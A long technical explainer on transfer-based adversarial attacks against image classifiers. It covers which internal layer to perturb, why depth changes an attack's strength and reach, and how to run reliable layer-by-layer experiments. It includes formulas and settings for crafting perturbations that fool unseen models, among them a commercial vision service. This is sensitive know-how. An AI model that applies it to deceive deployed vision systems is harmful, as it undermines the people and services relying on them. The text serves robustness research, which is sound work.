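# Choosing which layer of a neural network to attack: how depth affects the strength and reach of adversarial image perturbations

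## What it means to attack a layer

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a trained model misreads it, while a person still sees the same picture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, describes a photograph of a robin that the image classifier VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in directions computed from the model itself, makes VGG-19 misclassify the photograph. This limit on the change to each pixel is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). No general remedy exists, and the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists designing models that resist such images without losing accuracy as an open problem.

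Computing those directions requires the model's weights, which a tester often doesn't have for the target, the model they want to mislead. The usual solution is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the tester has in full, and then feed the perturbed image to the target. If the image misleads the target too, the attack has transferred. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens for MI-FGSM, a standard attack that pushes the surrogate's prediction away from the right label in ten small steps. They used 1,000 images, a budget of 16 out of 255, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 14.5% for a vision transformer. Transfer evidently depends a great deal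 on the backbone, meaning the architecture and trained weights that turn an image into features.

MI-FGSM perturbs an image to change the surrogate's output. In a feature disruption attack, the attacker instead picks one internal layer and disturbs the values there, ignoring the predicted label, in the hope that the target computes something similar.

### The objective

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs an array of numbers, its feature map. Write f_L(x) for the feature map that the surrogate produces at layer L from image x; in effect, f_L is the surrogate cut off at layer L. The tester fixes L, the attacked layer, and looks for a perturbed image x′ that solves

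maximise D( f_L(x′), f_L(x) ), with no pixel of x′ further than ε from the same pixel of x,

where D is some measure of distance. Guo and colleagues write the general adversarial objective in the same form, but with the output of the whole network in place of f_L. The formula contains no class label, so a tester can use it without knowing the right answer for the image or even the job the target does.

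An iterative attack solves this problem by repeating the same few steps. It runs the current image through the surrogate up to layer L, measures D, and uses backpropagation to work out how each pixel affects D. It then moves the pixels a small step in the direction that shifts D toward the attack's goal, and clips any pixel's total change to at most ε. Some attacks replace this loop with a generator, a second network trained once on many images to produce perturbations that disturb layer L. After training, the generator needs only a single pass per image.

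Four choices of D recur:

- **Euclidean distance.** The attack pushes the two feature maps as far apart as possible in the ordinary geometric sense.
- **Cosine similarity.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, train a generator to lower the cosine between the two feature maps, which changes the direction of the features whatever their size.
- **Spread of the feature map.** Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, minimise the standard deviation of f_L(x′), which flattens the feature map and needs no comparison with the clean one.
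- **Projection on a guide direction.** Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, start from an existing adversarial example and reward a shift at layer L that is larger than the one this example caused but points the same way.

Lu and colleagues give a short argument for why flattening a feature map hurts a model. A unit one step later computes a weighted sum w·a of the feature vector a. Lowering the standard deviation of a moves every entry towards the mean, which changes the weighted sum by an amount proportional to −Cov(w, a) / Std(a). If the unit responds strongly to the clean image, its weights line up with a, so the covariance is positive and the response falls. The argument covers only this one linear step, not what the remaining layers do with the weakened signal.

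Moving the objective inside the network does not by itself improve transfer. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with the same surrogate and budget as above, the guide-direction attack fooled the vision transformer on 12.8% of images, slightly fewer than MI-FGSM. A later feature-level method, the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, reached 52.7%. Raw strength figures from different papers are not comparable because their perturbation budgets differ. Lu and colleagues allow 16 out of 255, Zhang and colleagues allow 10, and Huang and colleagues allow 0.03 on images scaled from −1 to 1, or just under 4 out of 255.

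### From edges to classes

Depth might matter because layers hold different kinds of content. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. According to its appendix, layers 3a and 3b contain textures that are still very local. The first parts of objects, such as dog eyes, appear at 4a, and wheels and dogs on leashes appear at 4c. Units at 4d detect a particular kind of animal snout, and many units at 4e distinguish one species from another. This order is a tendency, since 4e still has some texture detectors and some of its units respond to more than one thing, such as both satellite dishes and sombreros.

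The pattern mostly holds in vision transformers, which use attention between image patches in place of stacked convolutions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports about 6,600 hand-labelled features, 200 per layer, in three transformers with different training: a supervised classifier; CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and text; and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. In the supervised classifier, colours and lines dominate the early layers and objects the late ones. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as the gap between two objects.

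### The experiment behind "general" and "specific"

People who attack layers often call early features general and late features specific. These terms come largely from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). That paper uses "transfer" in a different sense, to mean moving features from one network to another to see whether they are still useful.

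"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" randomly splits the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard photograph dataset, into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trains an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. For every n from 1 to 7, it then freezes the first n layers of the network trained on A, puts new layers on top and trains those on B. If the result classifies B as well as a network trained entirely on B, the first n layers are general, at least with respect to B. As a control, the paper also copies the first n layers from the network trained on B and retrains the layers above them on B. Any loss of accuracy in the control cannot come from the features being wrong for the task.

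The baseline network got 62.5% of the B images right. Against that baseline, the pattern by depth was as follows.

| Layers copied and frozen | Control (same classes) | Transfer (other classes) | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | no loss | almost none | none to explain |
| 3 | some loss | slight drop | broken co-adaptation |
| 4 to 5 | largest loss | clear drop | broken co-adaptation |
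| 6 to 7 | nearly back to baseline | clear drop, about 8 points by layer 7 | specialised features |

Co-adaptation means that neighbouring layers had learned to work together so closely that new upper layers could not relearn the interaction. Separating these layers causes most of the drop in the middle of the network, and specialisation is the main cause only at layers 6 and 7.

The distance between the tasks strongly affected accuracy. When A held only man-made things (551 classes) and B only natural ones (449), accuracy had dropped 25 points by the final copied layer. Features from the distant task still beat random, untrained filters, whose accuracy fell to near chance from the third layer on. Letting the copied layers keep learning instead of freezing them removed the loss and raised accuracy above the baseline by 1.6 points on average. These results come from one architecture and few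 runs per depth, as each network took nine and a half days to train. *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (Fayek, Cavedon and Wu, 2018) examines the question layer by layer on further datasets and tasks, and summarises the 2014 finding as initial layers being more transferable than final ones.

Work on newer models complicates this picture. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a large image model to match pictures with text and found that its best features for other tasks were in intermediate layers, with the best layer differing by task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) collects similar findings, including that networks trained to colour grey photographs have their most useful features for classification in the middle layers. These findings do not quite contradict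 the 2014 results, because the 2014 design trains every layer above the cut from scratch, which favours an early cut, whereas the newer tests use a layer's features more or less as they are. But generality is clearly not a single quantity that falls steadily with depth.

### Three kinds of transfer and their scores

How far an attack reaches depends on how the target differs from the surrogate.

In cross-model transfer, the target has a different architecture but classifies images into the same classes. Papers report either the target's accuracy on perturbed images, where lower means a stronger attack, or the success rate, which is the share of perturbed images the target misclassifies. Under the definition Wang and colleagues use, the two add up to 100%, so the success rate includes images the target would have misclassified anyway. For example, Huang and colleagues report that a GoogLeNet's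 accuracy falls from 94.9% on clean images to 58.6% under a basic attack computed on another network. That is a success rate of 41.4%, but the GoogLeNet already misclassifies 5.1% of clean images.

Cross-domain transfer means success against a classifier trained on other data with other classes. Zhang and colleagues build their attack using only ImageNet, then test it on classifiers for seven other datasets, from small pictures of house numbers to 200 species of bird. The score is again accuracy after the attack, which should be compared with accuracy on clean images. *NAT* (2025), which trains generators to attack individual neurons, reduces the average accuracy of nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers from 90.81% to 40.94%.

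In cross-task transfer, the target model performs a different task from the source model, so an effective attack is one that lowers the target's score on its own task, and counting wrong labels no longer works. For object detectors, which draw labelled boxes, the usual score is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box sufficiently. Average precision summarises how well the detector finds objects of one class without raising false alarms, and mAP is the mean over classes. For segmentation models, which label every pixel, the score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.

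Sometimes there are no ground-truth labels to score an attack against. Lu and colleagues attacked Google's commercial vision service, whose labels match no public dataset, so they used the service's own output on the clean images as the ground truth. The clean images therefore score 100 by definition. Their attack, generated using VGG-16, lowered the object detector's mAP to 32.9. This score measures how much the output changed, not how accurate it was, so it can't be compared with an mAP based on human annotation.

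Papers use these names differently. Wang and colleagues use "cross-dataset" when the target's training data differ, and "cross-domain" only for a shift in task and meaning. Anyone comparing papers has to check what the target was, rather than rely on the term used.

### The trade-off as a hypothesis

Together, the feature hierarchy and the 2014 result suggest a simple trade-off. Early layers hold edges and textures that any vision model needs, so attacking them should affect many models but harm each only a little, since many later layers can still dampen the disturbance. An attack on deep layers, whose features are specific to the surrogate's classes, should be strong against similar models and weak against others. Similar reasoning appears in attack papers. Lu and colleagues hypothesise that computer vision models share many low-level features, and Huang and colleagues aim for the latest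 layer whose features are still general enough to appear in other models.

This makes two predictions, and either can fail without the other. The first is about strength: damage to a target much like the surrogate should grow with the depth of the attacked layer. The second is about reach: damage should fade more slowly for early layers than for deep ones as the target changes from another backbone to other classes to another task. The first prediction already looks too simple for cross-model attacks, because *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that the success of attacks from one surrogate rose with depth and then fell.

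Neither prediction follows from the 2014 experiment, although attack papers cite it in support. Yosinski and colleagues measured whether newly trained upper layers can work with borrowed features. An attack depends on whether a disturbance within ε at the surrogate's layer L also disrupts a separately trained target whose upper layers have not been retrained. A feature can be useful across networks and still be hard to change within that budget. Two models can also detect edges with filters so different that a perturbation tuned to one has little effect on the other. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) accordingly defines adversarial transferability by whether perturbations made for one model still fool another. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) still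 overstates the 2014 result. It credits Yosinski and colleagues with first proposing that features transfer between different architectures, but their experiment copied layers only between networks of the same eight-layer design and included no attacks.

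## Why depth changes the strength and reach of an attack

The 2014 copying experiment cannot explain why attacks on some layers transfer better than attacks on others, so attack papers offer their own explanations. These range from a provable limit on how far early features can move to conjectures about what late features encode. Several may be true at once, and most concern an attack's strength more than its reach.

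### Limited room near the input

A perturbation within ε can move the output of an early layer only so far. As an illustration, take a linear filter in the first layer, pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and a budget of 16/255. The filter outputs a weighted sum of the pixels under it. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the sum moves by at most

|Σ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)| ≤ ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

If the absolute values of a filter's weights sum to 4, changing each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels can change the filter's output by at most 4 × 16/255, or about 0.25. The output rises by that much only if every pixel changes by the full 16 levels, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A convolutional layer applies the filter at many overlapping positions, and getting the largest change at each one often requires opposite changes to the same pixel, so the feature map as a whole usually changes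 less.

Whether a shift of 0.25 is large depends on the values the filter normally produces. Suppose the filter detects edges, with positive weights adding up to 2 and negative ones to −2, so its output always lies between −2 and 2. A shift of 0.25 barely changes the output for a sharp edge, which might be 2, but it can cancel or reverse the output for a faint edge, which might be 0.1. Layers also differ in scale, so a fair comparison of two depths divides the shift at each layer by the spread of that layer's features on clean images.

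Later layers can enlarge the limit. Continuing the illustration, a second-layer unit whose weights have an absolute sum of 3 can shift by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A ReLU between the two layers, which sets negative values to zero, cannot increase any difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated limits of this kind for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using Euclidean distance instead of the largest change to a single value. For each layer φ_k they bounded the constant L_k in

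‖φ_k(z + r) − φ_k(z)‖ ≤ L_k ‖r‖, for every input z and every change r.

For a layer of weights followed by a ReLU, L_k is at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The constants of successive layers multiply. The products below leave out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have their own bounds.

| AlexNet layer | Largest possible stretch | Product so far |
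|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | about 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | about 1,440 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | about 15,900 |
| Three fully connected layers | 3.12, 4 and 4 | about 793,000 |

These are upper bounds, and real perturbations stay far below them. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two reasons for the gap. One layer may never produce the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU and pooling tend to shrink distances. The gap widens with depth, and the calculated bound for GoogLeNet is almost ten trillion.

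In measurements, adversarial perturbations mostly grow as they pass through a network, though rarely at a steady rate. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compares random noise with adversarial perturbations on ten small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In the network's third stage, the noise shrinks, while the adversarial change grows sharply towards the end. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured the mean squared feature change at each stage of 12 trained networks and divided it by the change one stage earlier. On average, the largest of these ratios made up 70% of their sum. The largest ratio usually occurred late in the network, but in two VGG networks trained on ImageNet it occurred at the first step, from pixels to the first block. This exception may arise partly because the ratio doesn't correct for the different scales of pixels and features.

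How much a perturbation appears to grow with depth depends on the measure. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019), the perturbation grows through the convolutional layers by cosine distance but not by normalised Euclidean distance. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports growth from layer to layer and attributes it to the ReLUs, with the convolutions counteracting it. Since a ReLU cannot increase an absolute distance, this growth must be relative to something else, presumably the size of the features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead counts active features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. An iterative attack on ResNet18 multiplied the number of active features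 by 1.1 to 1.4 in the early and middle layers and by 2.8 in the last stage. A single-step attack left the number in the last stage close to its level for clean images, so the late jump depends on the attack as well as the network.

All these experiments used perturbations aimed at the model's output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, instead attacked chosen layers and tracked the effects through the layers of the surrogate and the target. Their targeted attack tries to make the features at one layer look like those of a particular wrong class. Attacks on early layers moved the features towards that class in the early layers, but this effect faded in later ones. The disturbance still grew through the later layers, though not towards any particular class, and the same images often made the target misclassify.

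The shallowest layer that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked in ResNet-50 comes after the fourth of its 16 blocks, so "early" in this experiment does not mean the first few layers. They left out the first 11 layers of VGG-19 because perturbing them had very little effect on classification, which is what we would expect if room is limited at those layers.

The limit itself has been proven, but the claim that it makes early attacks weak is still a conjecture. Lu and colleagues offer this conjecture to explain why flattening VGG-16's first layers does less harm than flattening its middle ones. No experiment above varies the room at a layer while holding the layer's content fixed.

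### Size in feature space is free

The budget limits the change to each pixel but does not determine the size of the resulting feature change. Suppose the filter from the illustration has 16 weights, each +0.25 or −0.25. A perturbation that changes every pixel by the full 16 levels shifts the filter's output by 0.25 if its signs match the weights, but typically by only about 0.06 if its signs are random. With n weights of equal size, the ratio of the two shifts is √n, so the gap is wider for larger filters.

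*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) develops the guide-direction attack of 2018, which enlarges the shift that an existing adversarial example causes at layer L. Part of the paper's case for attacking an internal layer is that the shift there can grow without making the perturbation more visible, whereas a larger perturbation in pixel space is also more visible. The attacker can therefore accept a less accurate direction in return for a larger shift, with no change in the pixel budget.

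*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) notes that larger disturbances in the middle of a network generally go with better transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested size and direction separately. Their surrogate and target were two VGG-19 networks with identical lower layers, so a given feature shift meant the same thing in both. Larger shifts along a fixed direction raised the classification loss of both networks. But among shifts that reached equally far along the guide direction, those that strayed further from it did less damage to the target. The guide-direction attack strayed only slightly, with a cosine of about 0.90 to the guide, but still did worse than smaller shifts that followed the guide exactly.

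The alternative that Li and colleagues propose shrinks the feature change before passing it to the rest of the surrogate. Write h for the layers up to the attacked one, g for the layers above it, y for the correct label and Loss for the classification loss. The attack solves

maximise Loss( g( h(x) + (h(x′) − h(x))/γ ), y ), with γ greater than 1.

A change scores well only if it still does harm at a fraction of its size. In the VGG-19 test, choosing changes by this score raised the target's loss to 4.54, compared with 4.08 for the guide-direction attack, even though the feature shift was smaller. A larger shift therefore helps only when its direction is right. Because the two networks shared their lower layers, the experiment does not show how a shift carries over to a target that learned its own lower layers.

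The method's results also weaken any general claim that early layers are poor places to attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, attacking at any of the first eleven positions tried, including the first layer, fooled 13 ImageNet models on more than 53% of images on average. The position used for the main results gave 57%. This attack uses the correct label and the whole surrogate, so it is not a pure feature disruption attack. Still, an early layer can be a good place to intervene when the objective also accounts for how later layers will process the change.

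### The best transfer direction

The fullest explanation of why transfer peaks before the last layers comes from Huang and colleagues' 2019 paper. It starts from an ideal that no attacker can compute. Take an image x and a large, finite set M of different convolutional networks. Among all images within the budget, let x* be the one that changes the prediction of the most networks:

x* = argmax over x′ of the number of m in M with m(x′) ≠ m(x).

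The best transfer direction is (x* − x)/‖x* − x‖, the unit vector from the original image towards x*. An ordinary attack on one surrogate gives a rough estimate of this direction, and the guide-direction attack works well if that estimate is good at the attacked layer.

Huang and colleagues tested how closely the direction found by I-FGSM, a basic iterative attack, matches the best direction for transfer. They estimated the best direction with a perturbation that fools four CIFAR-10 classifiers at once (ResNet18, SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet). They then passed both perturbed images through the surrogate and compared the feature shifts at each layer. The angle between the shifts was large near the input and fell with depth, so a late layer is a better place to follow the I-FGSM direction.

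Next they replaced the I-FGSM guide with the perturbation that fools all four models. If the angle explains the weakness of early layers, a better guide should help most there. The attack did become much stronger at early layers and gained little at late ones. This is good evidence that direction matters, but the improved guide came from the same models that served as targets, so we can infer little from it about how strong an early attack could be in practice.

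The other half of the explanation is the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the predicted class changes. Maximising a projection treats this boundary as a flat plane at right angles to the guide. At an early layer, many nonlinear steps remain before the output, so the real boundary is curved and the plane fits it badly. The fit improves with depth and becomes exact at the surrogate's final layer. For an attack to transfer, however, the plane must fit other models too. Huang and colleagues imagine a "true" boundary, given by the majority vote of many networks. They argue that in the last layers the surrogate's boundary is flatter than this one, so an attack there exploits a flatness specific to the surrogate.

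They tested this idea by adding three linear layers to ResNet18 just before its last layer. One variant had activation functions after the added layers, and the other had none, so it ended in a long linear stretch. In the variant with activations, transfer fell less steeply in the late layers, as the argument predicts, but the additional nonlinearities made attacks on earlier layers somewhat weaker. The result links the late drop to linearity in one small architecture. It doesn't measure the "true" boundary, which remains a thought experiment.

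Put together, three factors change as the attacked layer moves deeper:

- The guide comes closer to the best transfer direction, which strengthens transfer.
- The flat approximation fits the decision boundary better, which also strengthens transfer.
- Near the output, the surrogate's boundary becomes flatter than that of other models, which weakens transfer.

Transfer improves with depth until the loss outweighs the gains, so the best layer to attack is the last one before that point. Against the surrogate itself, only the improving fit matters, so strength should keep rising through the last layer. The results with ResNet18 as the surrogate show this difference. With its layers numbered from 0 to 6 and MI-FGSM supplying the guide, attacking layer 6 reduced the surrogate's own accuracy the most, to 2.3%. The three other models were most vulnerable to attacks on layer 4, which reduced their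 accuracies to between 30.4% and 37.7%. The paper's rule of attacking the last layer at which the disturbance still peaks is based on the same reasoning.

GoogLeNet fits this explanation less well. When it served as the surrogate, attacks on layer 3 of its 13 layers were more effective than attacks on layer 9 against all three targets. The margin was at most 1.3 percentage points, but both gains with depth should have made the layer 3 attacks clearly weaker. The explanation is also limited to one objective. An attack that flattens a feature map or pushes it away from the clean one has no guide, so the angle measurements don't apply to it.

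### Specific to the model or specific to the data

The drop at late layers also has a simpler explanation, which is that late features are specific to the surrogate. This is easy to see at the two ends of a network. Yosinski and colleagues point out that first layers trained on photographs nearly always learn oriented edge filters or colour blobs, whatever the dataset, while each unit in a classifier's last layer represents one of its classes. But "specific" can mean two different things, which attack papers often don't distinguish.

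A feature is model-specific if another network trained on the same data for the same task would not have it. It is specific to the dataset or task if it would disappear when the training images, classes or task changed. For example, a detector for one breed of dog may appear in every ImageNet classifier but in no classifier of house numbers. It would then be task-specific but not model-specific, so attacking it would be useful against other ImageNet classifiers but useless against a classifier of house numbers.

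Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, provide evidence that the two set in at different depths. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. For matrices X and Y with one row per image and one centred column per unit, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

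where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Among ten networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same position 99.3% of the time. Layers also corresponded across architectures. When one group of networks was trained on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, only the early layers were similar. Late layers can thus correspond across models and still differ across datasets.

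Features in different networks correspond only partly, though. In the penultimate layer, two CIFAR-10 networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions out of 64, matching the number of classes. *Convergent Learning* (2015) likewise found a core of shared features alongside rare ones that only one of the networks had learned. Neither paper includes a transfer attack, but an attacker who only maximises the size of the shift in late-layer features could easily shift them in directions that have no effect on other networks.

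In newer models, the pattern also depends on training. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared two supervised classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, with DINOv2 and with iGPT, a model that learns to predict the next pixel. Layers at similar relative depths generally matched best, except in iGPT, whose layers all resemble one another. To find where a network keeps simple visual content, they counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space shared its edge density, colour warmth or texture. In early layers the share was above 48% for every model, against 15.2% for a random arrangement. It fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. The specificity of late features is therefore partly a property of supervised classifiers. The comparison does not address whether this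 difference makes a deep attack on DINOv2 reach further.

Inkawhich and colleagues, who link feature specificity directly to attacks, call features "task/data-specific" when they fit the data without being tied to one architecture. The term can mislead, because such features are desirable for cross-model attacks. They hypothesise that features turn model-specific at the layer where targeted transfer peaks. The peak alone cannot support this explanation without circularity, because it is also used to locate the transition. Their supporting evidence comes from small classifiers trained to recognise ten classes from the features at each layer. Beyond the best layer for transfer, the outputs of these classifiers quickly became much more like the surrogate's own output. Attacks on the last layers also disturbed the end of the surrogate most, but did not always do the same to the target. All their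 models had learned the same ImageNet classes, so the experiment provides evidence about model-specificity but does not test dataset-specificity.

### Predictions for the three kinds of transfer

Each mechanism implies a different curve of attack strength against depth, depending on the target.

| Mechanism | Cross-model | Cross-domain | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited room near the input | Weak at the first layers | Weak at the first layers | Weak at the first layers |
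| Free size in feature space | Rises with depth while features still correspond | Rises, but stops earlier | Rises until the two tasks' features diverge |
| Three factors around the best transfer direction | Peaks before the last layers | No clear prediction, since the guide depends on the surrogate's classes | No clear prediction, for the same reason |
| Model-specific features | Drops near the output | Drops near the output if the architecture differs | Drops near the output if the architecture differs |
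| Dataset- or task-specific features | No drop | Drops well before the output | Drops where the tasks stop sharing features |

Most of these mechanisms lead to the same curve in cross-model transfer, with success low in the early layers, higher in the middle and lower again in the last layers. Testing each layer against other ImageNet classifiers can therefore show that a peak exists, but not why. Cross-domain targets separate the explanations better. If dataset-specificity matters, the best layer should move towards the input when the target's classes change, even if its architecture stays the same. That shift should be smaller for classifiers and object detectors built on ImageNet weights, because they may keep many of the surrogate's features.

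Varying the perturbation budget ε is another way to distinguish the mechanisms. If attacks on early layers are weak because the budget is too small, a larger ε should help them more than attacks on deep layers, where a small budget already produces large changes, and the best layer to attack should move towards the input. If they are weak because the guide points in the wrong direction, a larger budget alone should not close the gap with deep layers.

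## Designing a layer sweep that can be trusted

A layer sweep repeats one attack at several layers while keeping everything else the same, so it is the natural way to test the curves predicted above. Keeping everything else the same is difficult because a setting that suits one depth can weaken the attack at another, and the difference then looks like an effect of depth.

### Targets, layers and settings

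The tester first chooses which kind of transfer to measure, since this determines both the targets and the score. For cross-model transfer, the targets should come from several families, as in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which uses four convolutional networks and four vision transformers. Each target should also resize and crop its input as it would in normal use. Li, Guo and colleagues compared more than 30 attacks in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) and found that this preprocessing weakens them slightly. Under a basic attack computed on ResNet-50, the targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without the preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The gap is small, but the difference between neighbouring layers in a sweep may be no larger.

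The outputs of whole blocks are the safest candidates for the sweep. Inside a residual block, a skip connection carries part of the signal around the attacked layer, so the attack disturbs only part of what the next block receives.

The list should give each layer's module name and feature-map shape as well as its number, because the same number can refer to different places in different networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Huang and colleagues, layer 4 is the third of four groups of blocks in ResNet18, the second transition layer in DenseNet121, and the first block after a pooling layer in GoogLeNet. These layers are respectively 0.67, 0.44 and 0.33 of the way through their networks' lists. The steps between numbers are also uneven. In ResNet18, layers 0 and 1 are a convolution and the batch normalisation right after it, which at test time only rescales and shifts each channel, whereas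 later steps cross a whole group of blocks. A curve plotted against layer number can therefore look steep or flat simply because of the spacing.

The budget, step size, number of steps, optimiser and any random changes to the input should be the same at every layer, because these choices can move the best layer a long way. When Li and colleagues tuned the guide-direction attack for a vision transformer, ViT-B, the best position was 4 with a basic optimiser and 12 with a stronger optimiser and random input changes. The same switch moved the best position deeper for nine of their ten surrogates and left it unchanged for the tenth. The best layer found in a sweep may therefore not suit a variant of the attack.

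### Enough steps at every layer

Using the same number of steps for every layer is fair only if it is enough for all of them. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that the best number of steps and the best step size differ between attacks, and warned that benchmarks overlook such basic settings. Changing the attacked layer changes the objective, so the best settings could easily differ between layers too.

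Attacks that push features away from their clean values have an additional difficulty at the start. For squared Euclidean distance, the gradient with respect to the image is

2 Jᵀ ( f_L(x′) − f_L(x) ),

where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. At the clean image the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because it starts at its maximum. The usual remedy is to begin from a little random noise, which makes the result depend partly on chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) advises repeating attacks with random starts several times on each image. In a sweep the tester should average over the repeats, since keeping whichever start works best on the target would use information that a real attacker lacks. The guide-direction attack and the attack that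 flattens the feature map generally have a usable gradient at the clean image, so they don't need the noise.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends plotting success on the target against the number of steps to see whether an attack has run long enough. A layer sweep needs one such plot for each layer. If success is still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early. If success peaks and then falls, the attack has begun to overfit the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found that extra steps reduce transfer for some attacks.

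Success on the surrogate is a poor substitute for this plot. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, ran targeted attacks well past the usual 40 steps. One attack's success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while its success on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% and then fluctuated between 70% and 80%.

If doubling the number of steps changes the ranking of the layers, the original sweep was partly measuring how fast each attack converges. This check works only if the step size stays the same. Many papers set the step size to ε/T, where ε is the maximum change allowed to a pixel and T is the number of steps. With ε = 16/255 and T = 10, each step is 1.6/255, so a pixel reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. Doubling T then halves each step and leaves the total possible movement unchanged.

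Suya and colleagues prefer to compare attacks at equal running time. That makes sense for someone choosing an attack on limited hardware, but in a sweep it gives shallow layers more steps, because each step computes only up to the attacked layer. Running the attack on every layer until its curve levels off is a better way to isolate the effect of depth.

### Loss scale and the nonlinearity

Feature maps differ in size across layers. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the first group of blocks in ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 values and the last outputs 100,352. If every value changed by the same amount, a loss that sums squared changes would be eight times larger at the first group.

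Differences in the scale of the feature loss between layers are often harmless. As Zhao and colleagues note, iterative attacks commonly keep only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change any signs. Scale matters when the loss has a second term with a fixed weight, such as one on the predicted label, because the balance between the terms shifts with depth. It can also matter when low-precision arithmetic rounds small gradients to zero, or when a generator's training is sensitive to the size of the loss. A simple test is to multiply the feature loss by ten and run the attack again. If the result at some layer changes by more than it varies between repeats, scale is affecting the curve.

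The attack's objective also depends on whether the tester takes features before or after the nonlinearity. Suppose the attack pushes a unit's value from −0.5 to −3 before a ReLU. Measured there, this is a change of 2.5, but the ReLU outputs zero in both cases, so the rest of the network is unaffected. An attack on pre-ReLU features can therefore use its perturbation budget on changes with no effect. An attack on post-ReLU features avoids this problem, but the gradient through an inactive unit is zero, so the attack can't deliberately switch that unit on.

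If a sweep mixes features taken before the ReLU with features taken after it, the success rate tends to zigzag from one position to the next. This can happen by accident. Some implementations of VGG overwrite a convolution's output when they apply the ReLU, so code that saves the output without copying it ends up with the values after the ReLU. The tester can check for this by looking for negative numbers in the saved features.

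### How much of the curve is noise

If an attack fools about half of n images, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.25/n). That is 5 percentage points for 100 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.7 for 5,000, the number that Li and colleagues use. Differences between layers can be more precise than this, because every layer perturbs the same images. Let b be the number of images that fool the target only when the attack uses layer A, and c the number that do so only with layer B. The difference in success is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

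√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

If, out of 1,000 images, 70 fool the network only when the attack targets layer A and 50 only when it targets layer B, layer A leads by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would roughly double the standard error.

The results of Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem of using too few images. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate and the Carlini-Wagner attack supplying the guide, DenseNet121 kept 58.3% accuracy when they attacked layer 9 and 51.0% when they attacked layer 8. Every accuracy they report for this guide is a multiple of 1/96, apart from rounding, which suggests that they used 96 test images. If so, the 7.3-point gap is a difference of only seven images.

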